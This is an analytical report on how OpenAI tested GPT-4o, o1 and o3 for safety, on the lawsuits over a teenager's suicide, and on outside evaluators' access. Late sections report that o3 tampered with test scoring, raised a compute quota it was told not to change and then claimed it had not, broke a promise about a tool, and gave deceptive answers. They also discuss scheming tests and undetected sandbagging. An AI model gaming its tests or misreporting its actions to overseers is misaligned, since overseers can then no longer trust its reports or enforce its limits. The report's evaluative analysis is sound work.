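A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, which the representative said cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

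OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing of GPT-4o began. One of the Post's three sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." Employees objected to the compressed schedule, and many of them, though they expected the model to pass, were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new safety rules as an afterthought.

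The party is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies have to plan such events in advance and the fallback plan would have given OpenAI something to launch even if the final model had failed. The fallback plan is more revealing, because the leaders had prepared for a bad result by choosing an earlier version to release on the same day. That was a reasonable precaution if the team had tested the earlier version well. But it would have worked only if the tests caught the problem and someone recognised it as alarming within days, with help from an advisory group that had little time for review.

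OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with its White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* linked those continuing tests to the delay of the model's voice feature, which OpenAI then expected to release in the autumn.

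The Preparedness representative acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week had been sufficient to complete the tests and that he did not think the team had "skirted" them. He said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" and had concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

The representative's admission is the best evidence in the article, because he had strong reason to defend a process he had helped to run. It also narrows the dispute, because it supports the three critics' complaint that OpenAI had set the launch date first and then fitted the tests into the time before it. None of the three, as the Post quoted or paraphrased them, said that the company had skipped a test or ignored a bad result.

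### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, 87 days after the launch and about a month after the Post's article. Until then, users had no full account of how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o. The White House commitments called for such a report but set no deadline, so the delay did not violate them.

The document supports Held on one important point, that outside testing lasted far longer than a week. More than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages in total, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten of them started on early checkpoints that handled only sound and text, in single-exchange conversations. Thirty people then tested versions with early safeguards, and 65 tested later candidates in longer conversations. In the last phase, 65 people tested near-final versions through the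 voice feature of the iPhone app. Some must have taken part in more than one phase, since the numbers add up to 170.

The launch fell about ten weeks into this work, so "one week of testing" accurately describes only the final Preparedness evaluations. Those ten weeks are also a fairer comparison with GPT-4's six months, which covered repeated rounds of testing and retraining on unfinished versions. Ten weeks is still much less, although GPT-4o was a smaller step in written ability. OpenAI reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, already public for six months, on English text and code.

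But the red teaming only partly addresses the critics' concerns. The testers concentrated on speech, which OpenAI had not yet released in May. The model it launched that month could answer only in text. The company did not date the four phases of testing, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 100 testers had worked on anything close to the launch version by then. About text and images, it said only that it had evaluated them too and found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models.

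OpenAI gave the voice feature months more testing than the text model. During that testing, it found rare cases in which the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. It built a classifier that compares the output with an approved voice and blocks it if they differ, and reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Over the same period, it trained the model to refuse more requests to identify a speaker, and the share of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. A team probably could not have found and fixed such faults in a week.

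OpenAI wrote that it had run Preparedness Framework evaluations throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The final sweep is almost certainly the week of testing in the Post's story. The earlier evaluations fit the representative's claim that his team had already tested an earlier version, and they mean that the team had done some testing before the final model arrived.

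| Category | What OpenAI tested | Result | Grade before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, none at university level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| CBRN | Whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat; automated questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 69% on the automated questions | Low |
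| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers; synthetic voices against human ones | Text beat the human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons; voice did not beat humans | Borderline medium |
| Model autonomy | Tasks needed for a model to copy itself and acquire resources; machine-learning engineering | No successes in 100 trials of the copying tasks; none in 10 trials of the engineering tasks | Low |

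For the biology study, OpenAI trained a research version of GPT-4o that would answer dangerous biological questions without refusing. This met a requirement of the framework that outside testers had been unable to meet with GPT-4. OpenAI then randomly assigned experts and novices to use that version, the ordinary model or the internet. It wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous pathogens, to cover every main stage of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. OpenAI published no Preparedness results for the rest of the CBRN category.

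OpenAI did not date these evaluations or specify which checkpoint produced each number, so readers cannot tell from the document what the Safety Advisory Group knew in May. At least one study could not have fitted into the single week, because researchers tested how persuasive the voice feature was by surveying more than 3,800 people and asking for their opinions again a week after they had heard the model. The document, published in August, covers all the testing OpenAI had done by then, some of which may have come too late to inform the launch.

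Outside testing came too late to inform the release of GPT-4o's text version. OpenAI wrote that METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models, did their work after that release. METR tested a simple agent built on GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared its performance with that of people working under various time limits. It found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo tested for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its overseers to achieve a goal. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe but weak at using such knowledge when acting as an agent. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though it had made only a modest effort to draw out the model's full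 abilities.

These findings are reassuring, but they could not have influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had done slightly better with GPT-4, when the team that became METR tested early versions before the release. The later timing for GPT-4o broke no rule, because the framework, as the Post described it, called for third-party auditors only if the risks were high enough. The White House commitments required independent experts to take part in red teaming, and OpenAI had more than 100 taking part.

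### The persuasion grade

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported a more serious allegation. It said that OpenAI had cleared GPT-4o for release using incomplete data, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded an internal OpenAI standard for persuasion. If that is right, the short testing schedule led OpenAI to release a model without detecting that it exceeded the company's own standard.

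The system card partly supports this report. OpenAI had set its thresholds for persuasion in advance. To test the text version, it measured how much people changed their opinions on selected political topics after reading articles by GPT-4o or talking to chatbots based on it. It compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it did better in three of the twelve comparisons, and OpenAI judged that this "marginally crossed into medium risk". OpenAI rated the voice version low risk. Recordings of the model's voice shifted opinion 78% as much as recordings of people did, and live conversations with it shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person.

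The Journal's "standard" was probably the line between low and medium. If GPT-4o had crossed the line into high, the published medium grade would be false. That is unlikely, because in the published results GPT-4o could not consistently beat a competent article, let alone sway a whole country. OpenAI ran and reported the study itself, so the results are not independent confirmation, but a company hiding a high grade would have had little reason to admit to a medium one.

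The order of events is harder to establish, because OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group recommended the borderline medium grade after reviewing the results but did not date the review. If the group made its recommendation before May 13, the Journal's account of a later discovery needs another explanation. If it did so afterwards, OpenAI launched GPT-4o believing that it posed a low risk in a category where the risk was really medium. The Journal's version is plausible, because a persuasion study needs many human participants and is one of the harder evaluations to rush.

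### Why medium was enough

The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model graded low or medium, so the difference between the two did not affect the decision. GPT-4o was graded medium overall because of persuasion alone, and it had that grade even before OpenAI added safeguards.

The framework also had no rule about how long testing should take, so testing for one week did not break one. On the published evidence, OpenAI completed the steps the framework required. People inside the company who objected were complaining about how seriously each step was taken, which the rules did not cover.

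A grade that permits release does not show that the evaluation was sound. The framework's release rule applies to the grade regardless of how testers reached it, and a rushed evaluation is more likely to rate a model's risk too low than too high. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because testers have not yet found the prompts, tools or extra training that would bring it out. More time helps rule out the second explanation. Testers' effort can greatly change the results. GPT-4o reached 95% on coding questions from OpenAI's own research interviews when testers gave it 100 attempts at each question and required only one to succeed.

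Checking results also takes time. In the autonomy tests, an automated grader passed a few of GPT-4o's attempts, but people who read through the work found that the model had failed. In one case it had set up a web server as instructed but ignored the requirement that the server run a language model. Passing these attempts would have made GPT-4o look more capable than it was. An automated grader can also fail attempts that succeeded, and a team with a week has less opportunity to notice such errors.

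Even so, the grades were probably right. GPT-4o wrote and coded about as well as a model the public had been using since November 2023, so the employees had good reason to expect it to pass. Its results in cybersecurity and autonomy were far below a high grade. METR, which was not working to OpenAI's launch date, later found no significant advance over GPT-4. Nothing in the published record suggests that GPT-4o was dangerous at launch in any of the framework's four categories.

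The same schedule would be much riskier for a model whose results nobody could predict. If the Journal was right about persuasion, GPT-4o crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds and the company found out only after release. Fortunately, that threshold carried no consequences. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully or back them with credible methods. OpenAI itself provided the assurance for GPT-4o, three months late.

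### How the Raine family's lawsuit uses the week

The testing described in the Post's story later became an issue in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. His family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26, 2025, alleging that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the original complaint also alleged that Altman had moved up the release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible".

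The family's lawyers developed this argument in their *First Amended Complaint*, under the heading "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam". They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman set the launch for May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. To meet that date, they write, OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

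Much of this comes from the Post, including the party and the word "squeezed", but not the two most damaging details. The Post did not report that OpenAI had planned months of evaluations or that Altman had overruled anyone. It named Murati as one of the leaders who agreed to the fallback plan and did not describe Altman's part in the schedule. The lawyers attribute the planned months of evaluations to unspecified "reports" and give no source for the claim about Altman. He may well have done what they allege, since a launch date of this importance would normally need the chief executive's agreement, but a complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove. The claim that staff could not get more time for red teaming also has to be reconciled with a programme that ran from early March until late June.

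The lawyers overstate the evidence elsewhere too. They write that the rushed launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of senior safety researchers, beginning with Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the day after it. According to the Post, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, so the May launch can hardly have driven him out. They also cite William Saunders, a former research engineer who spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, before GPT-4o's week of testing, so his remark is evidence of a habit at OpenAI but cannot be a first-hand description of that week.

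Jan Leike is a more relevant witness because he led OpenAI's research on the long-term dangers of AI with Sutskever and was still there in May. When he resigned a few days after the launch, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That supports the employees who talked to the Post. But his specific complaint in the lawsuit is that his team struggled to get enough computing power for its research, which is a separate problem from the length of the tests.

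The family's larger difficulty is proving causation. The evaluations that OpenAI compressed into a week tested whether the model could help with hacking and biological weapons, persuade people on a mass scale, or act autonomously. None measured how the model would treat a suicidal teenager over several months, so another month of the same work would probably not have revealed the behaviour that the family describes. To connect the schedule with Adam's death, the lawyers need to show that OpenAI also cut short its ordinary safety work outside the framework.

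They try to do this through the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. They allege that from July 2022 to May 2024 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm, and that the new rules instead required it to keep talking. According to the complaint, the rushed schedule left OpenAI no time to resolve a conflict in these rules, which required the model to offer help in a crisis but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. If the lawyers are right about the rules, they bear much more directly on the alleged harm than anything in the Preparedness evaluations. However, the lawyers do not cite a witness or an internal document to show that the launch date caused the conflict, and OpenAI could have written the same rules even with another year.

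The family's best point about testing concerns how it was done. In August 2025, OpenAI published safety results for its next major model, GPT-5, with GPT-4o as a comparison. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when given one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. Adam had used it in long conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation continues.

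The lawyers infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts. That goes too far. The external red teamers held conversations of several exchanges in three of their four phases, and self-harm was among the subjects they covered. But red teaming finds examples and does not measure how often something goes wrong, so the company could have done all of it and still not have known the failure rate. It is also uncertain whether the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tested in 2025 behaved like the one it had launched, because the company updated the model in between. (The lawyers quote an admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", which referred to an update that came out after Adam's death.)

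OpenAI had seen a related warning sign by August 2024. The system card reported that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It described these cases as apparently benign and said OpenAI needed to study how such effects might develop over longer periods. OpenAI had therefore identified emotional dependence as an open question before Adam began using ChatGPT in September, and it kept the model on the market while it looked for an answer. This may help the family's case more than the seven days of testing, because the risk bears directly on what happened to him.

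In the complaint, the lawyers also allege a failure that no test before release could have prevented. They say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content as he wrote them, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company never ended a conversation. If this is accurate, OpenAI had the warning it needed and did not act on it.

### OpenAI's answer and the later suits

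OpenAI filed its response on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), released the same day, said the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats. The statement contains nothing about how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

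Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* quotes remarks to NBC News in which Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, accused OpenAI of ignoring "how GPT-4o was rushed to market without full testing". "Without full testing" goes beyond what the Post's sources said, and the Preparedness representative had expressly denied it, saying that the team completed the tests under pressure.

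Other families' lawyers have repeated the claim and made it sound more certain. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* traces it to complaints filed in November 2025 by the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent plaintiffs. It also appears in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a June 2026 suit over the death of a 24-year-old woman, and in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In the opening pages of both, the lawyers state as fact that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week, whereas the Raines' lawyers had qualified the claim with "according to reports".

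Both complaints also put events in the wrong order. They describe Leike's warning about "shiny products" and Altman's reply that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it, then allege that OpenAI broke this promise by rushing GPT-4o to market. Leike issued his warning after the May 13 launch, so the launch could not have broken a promise Altman made in reply. The Lines complaint adds Sutskever's and Murati's accusations about Altman's honesty, which arose from earlier disputes and provide no new evidence about the testing of GPT-4o.

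The later complaints repeat the Post's account without independently corroborating it. The Post's sources were three anonymous critics and a company representative who confirmed the single week of testing. The complaints quote the same after-party remark, and their passages on testing introduce no new witness to what happened in May 2024.

The suits, in which Microsoft is also a defendant, are now moving through the California courts together. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions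 of law and fact in the cases, which came from several counties. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described separate suits against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general announced in October, with many accusations similar to those Meta had recently settled.

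A central dispute in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, they would have to rely more on negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The week of testing and the company's decisions in April and May 2024 would then matter more, and the families would have more reason to seek the internal messages that could show who set the launch date and whether anyone asked for more time.

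## o1 and o3: testing time cut from months to days

After GPT-4o's single week of final testing, OpenAI said it was committed to allowing more time in future. On April 11, 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testing had instead become shorter. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months.

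Their complaints centred on o3, which OpenAI released five days later. It is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. These models are better than GPT-4o at science and programming, so they could also be more useful to someone planning a biological attack or a computer break-in.

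One person testing o3 told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", and called the change "a recipe for disaster". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also quotes someone familiar with GPT-4's testing, who said testers had six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. That person said OpenAI was "just not prioritising public safety at all". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had described the Bing test in India, pointed out that no law required AI companies to tell the public what their models could do. "And they're all in a rush," he added, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

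OpenAI replied that it had made its testing faster and more efficient by automating some of the tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and put safeguards in place. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports OpenAI's answers to two narrower complaints. The company said that the unfinished versions it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no agreed standard required it to test fine-tuned models, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

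The argument about automation is close to an admission that testing took less time, because it is an explanation for the reduction, not a denial of it. Whether the shorter tests were worse depends on how long testers had, which versions they tested and how hard they tried to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's system cards and the outside evaluators' own reports contain evidence on all three.

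### How long outside testers had

If the GPT-4 tester remembered correctly, anyone who stopped testing after a week would have judged that model safer than it was. Later testers knew what earlier ones had found and could look for it on the first day, but that knowledge didn't help them find new dangers.

METR has the best-documented testing times of the outside evaluators. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. METR received o1-mini, a smaller model, on August 28, 2024, and the stronger o1-preview on September 3. It finished on September 9, three days before the launch, so it had six days with o1-preview. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

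METR had longer to test o3. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR's own report, as miclchen quotes it, gives three weeks. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had received before the release was more than two weeks (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

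These figures are compatible with the accounts of people who said they had less than a week. The survey covered only the longest period, and METR may have started earlier than others. Some of the newspaper's sources may have been counting from the day they received a late version of the model. The claim that testing had fallen to days was probably true of some o3 testers, but not of METR.

| Model and release date | METR's time | What METR tested | METR's conclusion |
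|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | Six days | The model before its release | No more capable than the best public model, but with no confident upper limit |
| o3, April 16, 2025 | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | No indication of significant catastrophic risk, but only limited assurance |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Three weeks | Pre-release access from July 10, including the model's reasoning | Dangerous autonomy unlikely, with more confidence in the measurements |

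After a short test of o1-preview and o1-mini, METR wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" their abilities. It had measured what the models did in its tests, but could not rule out that they would do much better with other prompts or tools. This is a weaker assurance than a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's red teamers had more time with the o1 models than METR did. They had access to various versions for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024.

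Neither GPT-4o's week of tests nor METR's six days broke any rule OpenAI had set for itself. Short tests were also not unique to OpenAI. According to miclchen, Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. METR had less time than that for its work on o1-preview and o3. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which would just meet the standard if access continued until launch day.

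### Tests on unfinished versions

Companies often keep training a model while testers examine a checkpoint. The later training may add skills or change the model's behavior, so a reassuring test result may no longer apply to the released version. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that relying on checkpoints was bad practice.

The system cards confirm that testers worked on checkpoints. Red teamers examined the o1 models at different stages of training and safeguard development. The o1 system card states that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested "a version of" o1 before release. METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints" of o3. Red teamers who looked for weaknesses in how o3 handled images received several near-final checkpoints. OpenAI grouped their results together, so readers cannot see whether the checkpoints behaved differently.

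But OpenAI did test the final version of o3. It wrote that it had run evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates", the versions it intended to release. The launch candidates refused every request for operational planning in a set of long questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI also wrote that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates. If so, METR, which reported on earlier checkpoints, either received the launch candidate too late to evaluate it or was not among the assessors who received it.

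The final sweep of automated tests addresses part of the complaint. It could have detected a change if later training had raised o3's score on a question about laboratory methods, but it was much less likely to detect a new kind of behaviour that nobody had written a test for. Human testers explore a model to find such behaviour. OpenAI's claim that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models may well be true, but the company asked the public to take this largely on trust.

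Testing an early version can also make a model look worse than it is. Leonard Tang, chief executive of Haize Labs, which OpenAI paid to red-team GPT-4o, said in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that most companies add safety training towards the end. A tester who gets a harmful answer from an early checkpoint may have found a fault that the company is about to fix. The danger for the public is that later training may add an ability after the experts have finished testing. OpenAI broke none of its promises by testing checkpoints or by keeping the tests short.

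The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates some of the versions more precisely. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, tested a version of GPT-5's reasoning model from July 13 and a variant without safety training from July 26. These versions predated the release by 25 and 12 days. The dates at least show how much time remained for the model to change.

### Fine-tuned testing

The complaint most clearly tied to a promise is about testing fine-tuned models. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to testing versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Ordinary training may give a model most of the knowledge needed for a dangerous task without making it good at applying that knowledge. A state or criminal group that could train the model further might then get much more out of it than a tester who only asks questions.

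The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released before o3, said GPT-4o could complete a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The omission mattered because, if fine-tuning could make GPT-4o succeed, a failure by o1 without fine-tuning would not show that o1 would still fail after similar training.

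CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for backing away from its commitment to test fine-tuned models. The LessWrong essay *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* argues more broadly that safety tests should examine the strongest version of a model, because testing a weaker one gives false comfort. A commenter named Daniel, apparently Kokotajlo, recalled telling colleagues in 2022 that tests for dangerous capabilities would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He wrote that his colleagues had agreed it would, but that almost three years later fine-tuning was still not a normal part of the tests.

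Another comment on the essay points to a limit of this argument. A company cannot test the most capable version of a model before release, because users go on to build better tools and programs around it. That is a good reason to leave a margin for error, but it does not justify omitting a kind of extra training that evaluators already know how to do.

OpenAI did some custom training for o3, producing a version that answers unsafe requests, as it had for GPT-4o. It called this version "helpful-only". This removes a major obstacle to measurement, because testers learn little about whether a model knows an answer if it refuses to give one. But training a model not to refuse is different from teaching it virology or hacking. The o3 system card gives helpful-only training as an example of its methods and adds that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability than the tests did. OpenAI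 therefore called its results a "lower bound" on what the model could do.

SecureBio's later results suggest that helpful-only versions can score lower than even the ordinary model. On its test of knowledge about human pathogens, o3 scored 58.3%, while a helpful-only o3 dated April 3, 2025, scored 46.0%. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 53.7%, and its helpful-only version scored 42.9%. The extra training may have made the models lose some knowledge, or the versions may have differed in other ways. Either way, testers who relied on the helpful-only scores alone would have underestimated both models.

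Outside evaluators could not make up for the shortened testing. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that the deepest access any of them had received before the release was to a helpful-only or base model, the third of five levels. The two higher levels were a fine-tuning interface and direct access to the model's internal workings.

If the Financial Times was right about o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI did not keep its own commitment for those models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, but it had set such a standard for itself. The same charge does not automatically apply to o3, the model that had prompted the report, because OpenAI released it under the framework it rewrote that month.

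### What the tests found in o3

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach the "high" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It was still some way below the cybersecurity threshold. Given 12 attempts at each task, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges, but it could not break into either of two simulated networks unless the testers gave it part of the solution as code. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested it on 36 of its own challenges. It solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

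OpenAI's models were much closer to the high threshold in biology. OpenAI wrote that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have met that threshold. Four months later, it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as high in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but was taking the step as a precaution, partly to prepare for stronger updates. Yet SecureBio found the helpful-only version of that model broadly similar in capability to the helpful-only o3.

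OpenAI changed how it handled an uncertain case, not how it measured the model, so this does not prove that it misgraded o3. But the change does mean that the missing fine-tuned tests mattered most in biology, where a modest improvement from extra training might have changed the grade. The public version of o3 refused the most dangerous planning questions in OpenAI's tests, so the risk depended largely on whether someone could get past those refusals.

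Testers also found that o3 cheated. In about 1% of METR's task attempts, the model tried to get a high score without doing the work. On one task, making a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer. METR found o3 more capable than other public models and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about an hour and a half.

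Apollo Research tested whether o3 would break rules that kept it from reaching a goal. In one test, the model had 100 computing credits, too few for its job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and then told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit. In another test, it promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. Apollo found less scheming than in o1 and thought scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but warned that without proper monitoring the model could cause smaller harms, such as misleading a user about a mistake in code. The system card gives no duration for Apollo's tests.

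The evaluators therefore caught an important fault in the time they had, and OpenAI disclosed it but released the model anyway. When the company later checked a large set of conversations representative of real use, its monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses, compared with 2.1% for a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. When asked about images that the testers had removed, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task, so perhaps o3 needed more time for repairs as much as for tests.

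METR's evaluation of o3 was also limited by its access to the model. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, but warned that sandbagging would not necessarily show in the model's outputs. Detecting it reliably would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning, which more testing time alone would not have made possible.

### Months in 2023 and days in 2025

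The headline contrast between months and days exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's six months covered a whole cycle of testing and retraining, while METR's days with o1-preview were one organisation's access to one model shortly before its launch. The six weeks of red teaming for the o1 models are closer to GPT-4's six months, but still only about a quarter as long.

The length of a testing period is also a poor measure of effort. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5's reasoning model, or about 12 hours each on average. Lauren Kahn spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4 in a programme that lasted much longer. A professional team with prepared tests can do more in two weeks than a volunteer who logs in occasionally for six months.

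The people who spoke to Sherwood News in 2024 were more satisfied than those who spoke to the Financial Times. Sherwood interviewed four of OpenAI's red teamers, including Tang and Nathan Labenz, and most of them thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust, well-planned process. They had been able to carry out their tests, and OpenAI did not seem to be rushing, though they described the work as hectic. One had tested five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months. Most said the company listened to their findings and made changes. Another tester described the staff running the GPT-4 project as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

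These accounts carry some weight because two of the four people who gave them spoke anonymously and had no obvious need to flatter OpenAI. Tang's company had received money from OpenAI, but he also said that nobody should take the big AI companies' safety claims at face value. However, Sherwood describes work on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which cannot show that the testers of o3 were wrong. That work was also mostly red teaming, which OpenAI spread over months, while the Preparedness tests and METR's evaluations came close to the launch. So both groups could be describing their own part of the process accurately.

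Automation accounts for some of the time saved. A company that has already written its biology questions and built its simulated networks can run these tests on a new model in hours and repeat them on every checkpoint. OpenAI could also compare o3 with o1 on most tests, whereas GPT-4's testers had no equally close predecessor to use. But people still had to check the results, as they had with GPT-4o. For example, METR had to identify o3's tampering and score those attempts as failures.

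OpenAI's case for shorter tests is weaker because o3 was a large advance over earlier models. GPT-4o had solved 1% of professional-level hacking tasks with ten attempts at each, and less than a year later o3 solved 59% with twelve. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but the differences are unlikely to explain most of that gap. METR also found that o3's abilities exceeded what METR had projected from earlier trends. When models improve faster than evaluators expected, there is more reason for people to do exploratory testing, but the evidence suggests that o3 got less of it than GPT-4 did.

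### Access after o3

OpenAI gave evaluators more access when it tested GPT-5. Several groups could read the model's chain of thought, and those working on biology and cybersecurity tested it both with and without safeguards. OpenAI described these arrangements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025).

METR called its GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward" in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters METR could not observe, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In a later summary of its finding, METR said that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose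 risks by automating AI research or by letting a model spread out of control. The extra access strengthened that conclusion more than the few extra days could have.

Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning model. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so it was not a neutral evaluator. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT through malicious instructions hidden in connected services. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before the release.

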